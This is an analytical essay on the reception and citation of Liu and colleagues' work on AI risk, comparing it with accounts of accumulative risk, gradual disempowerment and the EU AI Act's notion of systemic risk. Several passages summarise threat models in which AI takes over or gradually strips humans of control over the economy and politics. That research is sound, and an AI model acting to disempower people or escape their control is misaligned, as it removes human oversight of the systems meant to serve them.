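The 2018 article lists ways AI could weaken society but, unlike two later accounts, doesn't trace any of them from beginning to end.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, the catastrophe builds up:

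1. AI causes many lesser harms, such as convincing fakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs.
2. The effects spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. They amplify one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
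4. Society gradually loses its capacity to absorb shocks, until a modest event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and people with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is very close to a boring apocalypse, but it adds an explanation of how AI would create the weaknesses. However, an engineered pathogen could be an enormous hazard even to a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the accumulated weaknesses contribute to the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also sets aside where the critical threshold lies, and the last step is open to the same doubt about permanence as Liu's argument.

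Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no collapse:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%.
2. Companies hand work and decisions to AI, because those that keep people in charge lose to competitors. The expectation of automation also discourages investment in human skills, which speeds up the change.
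3. People lose their wages, and with them their influence as workers and consumers. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens are represented.
4. The companies that benefit use their wealth to influence politics and culture, so people can't easily use one system to correct another.
5. Humans become permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

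The economy might grow throughout this process. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but no longer have much say in what the economy does. In the absolute version, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs.

The difference from Kasirzadeh's account matters for the objection about collapse, because a society that has fallen apart may rebuild, while people who have lost control of a thriving economy would have to take it back from systems stronger than they are. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a better argument for permanence than either Kasirzadeh or Liu. But their argument assumes that AI can replace people in almost every role, and that governments won't find a way to preserve human influence when it does.

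Their account also fits poorly with Liu's formula, which defines a hazard as an external source of harm. They locate the source in the ordinary use of AI by companies and governments, which is hardly external to society. Other large hazards also arise within society, since states build nuclear weapons and industries emit greenhouse gases. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) likewise traces risks and opportunities to how societies invest in infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology.

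Liu and colleagues came close to the idea of gradual disempowerment in one entry of their table of exposures. That entry describes economic and political processes that start with legitimate goals and then pursue them in increasingly perverse ways. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that AI could follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. They also explain why the usual corrections would stop working.

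### What the legal classes add

Unlike either of the later accounts, Liu's taxonomy sorts weaknesses into classes that match kinds of legal fault. Kulveit and colleagues observe, for example, that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. If a legislature has never considered this difference, that would be an omission under Liu's scheme, and the obvious response is to fill the gap. If experts have warned about the consequences of a tax rule that rewards replacing workers and the legislature keeps it anyway, that is closer to negligence, and the rule needs correcting.

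The insecurity of the devices Kasirzadeh describes could also be intentional. Liu and colleagues give the example of an intelligence service that discovers a flaw in critical software and keeps it secret in order to attack rivals. A technical standard for manufacturers would not fix this, because the state wants the flaw to remain. Parliament would have to restrict what the service may keep secret.

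Kulveit and colleagues suggest responses, including efforts to protect human influence and to measure how much of it people have lost, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Liu's classes help a legislator see what kind of rule is missing, but not whether it would survive lobbying by the companies that profit from its absence.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that two accounts, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, both show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or redirected them.

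Whether steady damage ruins a society or leaves it poorer but stable can depend on how fast people repair it. Suppose a society has 100 points of capacity to cope with shocks, and AI destroys 5 points a year. If people repair 10% of the accumulated loss each year, the loss levels off at 50 points, where annual repair equals annual damage. If they repair only 4%, the loss would level off at 125 points, which is more than the society has, so its capacity runs out after about 40 years.

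Jedlička is right that neither account gives much reason to expect the lower rate of repair rather than the higher one. But he somewhat overstates how far they ignore resistance. He and they disagree about whether it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of doing so. In terms of the example, they expect the rate of repair to fall as the damage grows. Kasirzadeh includes citizens who resist surveillance, though their resistance provokes more of it.

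Opposition could also make things worse. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. He compares this effect to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Liu and colleagues raised a milder version of this worry in 2018, when they suggested that public anxiety about AI might lead to rushed and counterproductive regulation.

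### The official meanings of "systemic risk"

In research on finance and other networks, "systemic risk" usually means the risk that connections between the parts of a system could bring down the whole. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines it differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the models.

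High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the law presumes a general-purpose model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such capabilities should be necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as a systemic risk. Otherwise, a leading model with nearly perfect safeguards would count as one simply for being advanced.

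Tying systemic risk to general-purpose models can also leave out dangerous models. The Act's accompanying code of practice treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as central examples of systemic risk. Yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that the Act is unclear about whether a biological model such as ESM3, which works with proteins, is general enough for the rules to apply.

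The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats "systemic risks" as a separate category from malicious use and malfunctions. In the 2026 edition, this category covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists another overview that similarly divides risks into bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen would therefore be a systemic risk under the European code but malicious use in Bengio's report.

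Neither official meaning matches Liu's idea of a vulnerability, although the one in Bengio's report is closer. Suppose most European banks use the same small program to decide who can borrow, and a fault in it stops lending across the continent. The program is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's provisions on systemic risk would not apply, though its separate rules for high-risk systems probably would. Under Liu's approach, a regulator would examine the banks as well as the program, including whether any bank could still lend without it.

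## Who cites this work, and for which ideas?

The paper on legal disruption by Liu and colleagues has far more citations than Liu's other two main works. Scopus, a database that tracks citations mostly in journals, conference papers and books, listed 45 citations for it as of April 2026, 16 for Liu and colleagues' article on boring apocalypses as of January 2025, and 8 for *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* as of December 2024.

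These dates are up to 16 months apart, so a small difference between the counts would mean little, but the disruption paper's lead is too large for the dates to explain. Until January 2025, the boring apocalypses article gained about two and a half citations a year. At that rate, it would have had about 19 by April 2026, less than half the disruption paper's total, even though the boring apocalypses article is two years older.

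The choice of database matters more. In May 2021, Google Scholar showed 24 citations for the boring apocalypses article, 50% more than Scopus showed over three years later. Google Scholar includes many theses, preprints and reports that Scopus leaves out, and both miss most forum posts, where people discuss a lot of AI risk research. The university lists the 2024 reprint, a chapter by Liu and colleagues, separately, with 142 downloads and no citation count, so citations of the chapter may not add to the article's total.

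Some of the citations also come from Liu and his co-authors. One of the power article's eight citations probably comes from the disruption paper, and two of the boring apocalypses article's sixteen probably come from the disruption paper and the Covid-19 article.

Even an independent citation may only mention Liu's name in a long footnote. A paper may also use the concepts of hazard, vulnerability and exposure without drawing on Liu, because he and his co-authors took them from disaster studies, and anyone else can do the same. The phrase "boring apocalypse" or the four classes of vulnerability would be better evidence of influence, because those are their own.

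### A neglected alternative

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) probably contains the most substantial outside discussion of the boring apocalypses article. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they regard as the original and most influential school in the study of existential risk. This approach holds that our technologically enhanced descendants could live much better lives than ours, that the best future contains as much well-being as possible, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to protect that future.

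One of their complaints is very close to Liu's. They argue that this school equates risk with hazard, so it looks for single dangers that could kill everyone and neglects how these interact with weaknesses in society. They think researchers should ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk.

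But Cremer and Kemp don't credit this argument to Liu. They explain his three terms in a note and list them, along with the scheme by Avin and colleagues, among the few attempts at an alternative framework. They add that such attempts are much less well known than the dominant approach and "have found little application thus far".

Cremer and Kemp's evidence includes Google Scholar citation counts. Liu's article had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 combined. That ratio of about 44 to 1 exaggerates the difference, because Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and had much longer to collect citations. Bostrom's papers averaged roughly 39 citations a year each and Liu's roughly 8, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect.

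Cremer and Kemp draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and other climate risk research to describe the kind of risk assessment they want. Their model has four components: hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response. "Response" covers the dangers of trying to reduce a risk, as when a government takes emergency powers against a threat and then keeps them. The first three components match Liu's formula, but Cremer and Kemp cite the IPCC for them.

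They also criticize the alternative frameworks for offering no new definition of existential risk and for ignoring response risks. The first criticism is correct in Liu's case, since he and his co-authors mostly accept Bostrom's definition. The second seems only half right. Liu's formula has no term for responses, but the article does warn about the dangers of easy technical fixes and rushed AI regulation. Someone who wanted to add a fourth term for responses could start from those warnings.

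### How widely adopted is the approach?

Three years later, Beard and Hobson (2024) assessed the article much more favourably in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which reprints it alongside *Democratising Risk*. The book's opening chapter divides the study of existential risk into three waves. The first, in the 2000s, was a small group of transhumanists, who hoped that technology would transform human beings but feared that it could destroy them. The second brought in effective altruists, who try to find out how a person can do the most good. The third began in the late 2010s and pays more attention to complex systems. Beard and Hobson present Avin's and Liu's articles as key original sources for this shift.

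In a note at the head of the chapter by Liu and colleagues, the editors describe its approach, based on understanding vulnerability and exposure, as "now widely adopted". They name chapters 12 and 20 as examples of its use, though neither chapter cites Liu.

*Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Chapter 12, by Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024) at least takes an approach similar to Liu's. Research on global volcanic risk has concentrated on the very largest eruptions. Mani and her co-authors argue that a moderate eruption can also cause global damage if it happens near infrastructure the world depends on.

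Their main example is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times larger but cost only about $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. The difference came largely from exposure, because the Icelandic ash drifted into some of the world's busiest airspace.

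Mani and colleagues identify seven such "pinch points". One is northern Taiwan, where ash could disrupt production of most of the world's advanced computer chips. Another is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where at least 17 submarine cables run. An earthquake in 2006 set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables there, and eleven ships needed 49 days to repair them. A volcano could trigger similar landslides.

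This is a very good illustration of how an ordinary hazard can become a global problem, but the catastrophe is far below the existential level. In the most costly scenario they cite, an eruption of Mount Rainier near Seattle reduces world output by up to $7.63 trillion over five years, less than 2% of what the world produces in that time.

The idea also probably didn't come from Liu. Mani and colleagues cite Avin's article when they introduce critical systems, and they don't use Liu's classes of vulnerability. The editors likewise credit Avin's approach in their note to the chapter.

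The case for chapter 20 is weaker. In *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (2024), Ingram explains a method he developed, which a coalition of sixteen governments adopted in June 2019. Diplomats begin with ambitious visions of a safer world but stay willing to change them. They try to understand why their opponents disagree, make proposals that invite a reply, agree on small early steps and adjust their plans as they learn what works.

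Ingram does not analyse hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. He uses the word "vulnerabilities" once, for the military weaknesses that a state might reveal by being open about its weapons. The nearest overlap is his concern that policies of launching missiles on warning of an attack could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. Liu and colleagues count this readiness to launch as an intentional vulnerability. But many people worry about this, and Ingram cites a book on nuclear weapons for it. Beard and Hobson don't explain why they chose his chapter as an example.

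The approach can therefore reasonably be called "widely adopted" only if it means paying attention to vulnerability and exposure in general, which disaster and climate researchers did anyway. The two chapters provide no evidence that the particular taxonomy in Liu's article was widely adopted, and Cremer and Kemp's "little application" looks closer to the truth for that taxonomy.

The editors' commentary is better evidence of influence than the chapters they name. Beard and Hobson use Liu's and Avin's articles together to argue that people should stop treating AI, engineered diseases, climate change and nuclear war as separate existential risks, because the same weakness, such as a food system that relies on just-in-time delivery, can contribute to many catastrophes. They conclude that researchers are studying one more or less unified phenomenon. This is more than a passing citation, since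 they use Liu's concept to reach a conclusion about the whole field. But Hobson works at CSER, which hosted the 2016 talk by Liu and his co-authors, so this doesn't show influence in a distant field.

### An objection from security studies

Hobson had written about existential risk a year earlier, in *Existential security* (2023) with Corry. The paper discusses a proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears to extend the idea of security from states to humanity as a whole. It cites Cremer and Kemp rather than Liu, including on the unequal exposure of different people to extreme risks.

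Hobson and Corry's argument nevertheless poses a problem for the idea of boring apocalypses. They distinguish a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. Governments have traditionally used threats to justify exceptional measures. If they start to use risks in the same way, security policy could spread into almost every part of life, since almost anything can be a condition for some future harm.

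Liu's list of vulnerabilities is broad enough to include distrust of the authorities. A government that accepted such distrust as potentially existential would have an excuse to control a great deal, including what people say about the government. Liu and colleagues would presumably reply that they want ordinary law and policy, not emergency powers. That would partly answer the concern, but the word "existential" may still make an emergency response easier to defend.

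### Legal disruption and power

It is harder to separate independent interest in legal disruption from the work of Liu's own circle, because he has done a lot to spread the concept himself. According to his University of Copenhagen profile, he has supervised doctoral researchers including Maas and Sue Anne Teo, runs a doctoral course called "Models of Legal Disruption" and leads a popular master's course on the subject. The journal *Retskraft* published a special issue of final papers from the master's course.

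A school of this kind is a form of influence, and its students may later apply the model in places where Liu has never worked. But their citations are weaker evidence that the model is useful than citations by lawyers who found it independently, and the total of 45 does not separate the two.

Liu's citation count may also be too low, because a scholar who borrows the model's three legal responses may cite only Maas's 2019 article. The account of disruptive moments and the link between those moments and the three responses belong more clearly to the 2020 paper. An article that used these ideas to analyse a new technology would be stronger evidence of the paper's influence than one that cited it for the general claim that AI challenges the law.

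The power article has had the least visible influence. It has only eight citations, one of them probably Liu's own, so a single new one could noticeably change this assessment. Writers on AI and power have little need to cite Liu, because the theory he adapted is famous. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, for instance, drew directly on Lukes. The clearest documented use of the article is still the one in the disruption paper.
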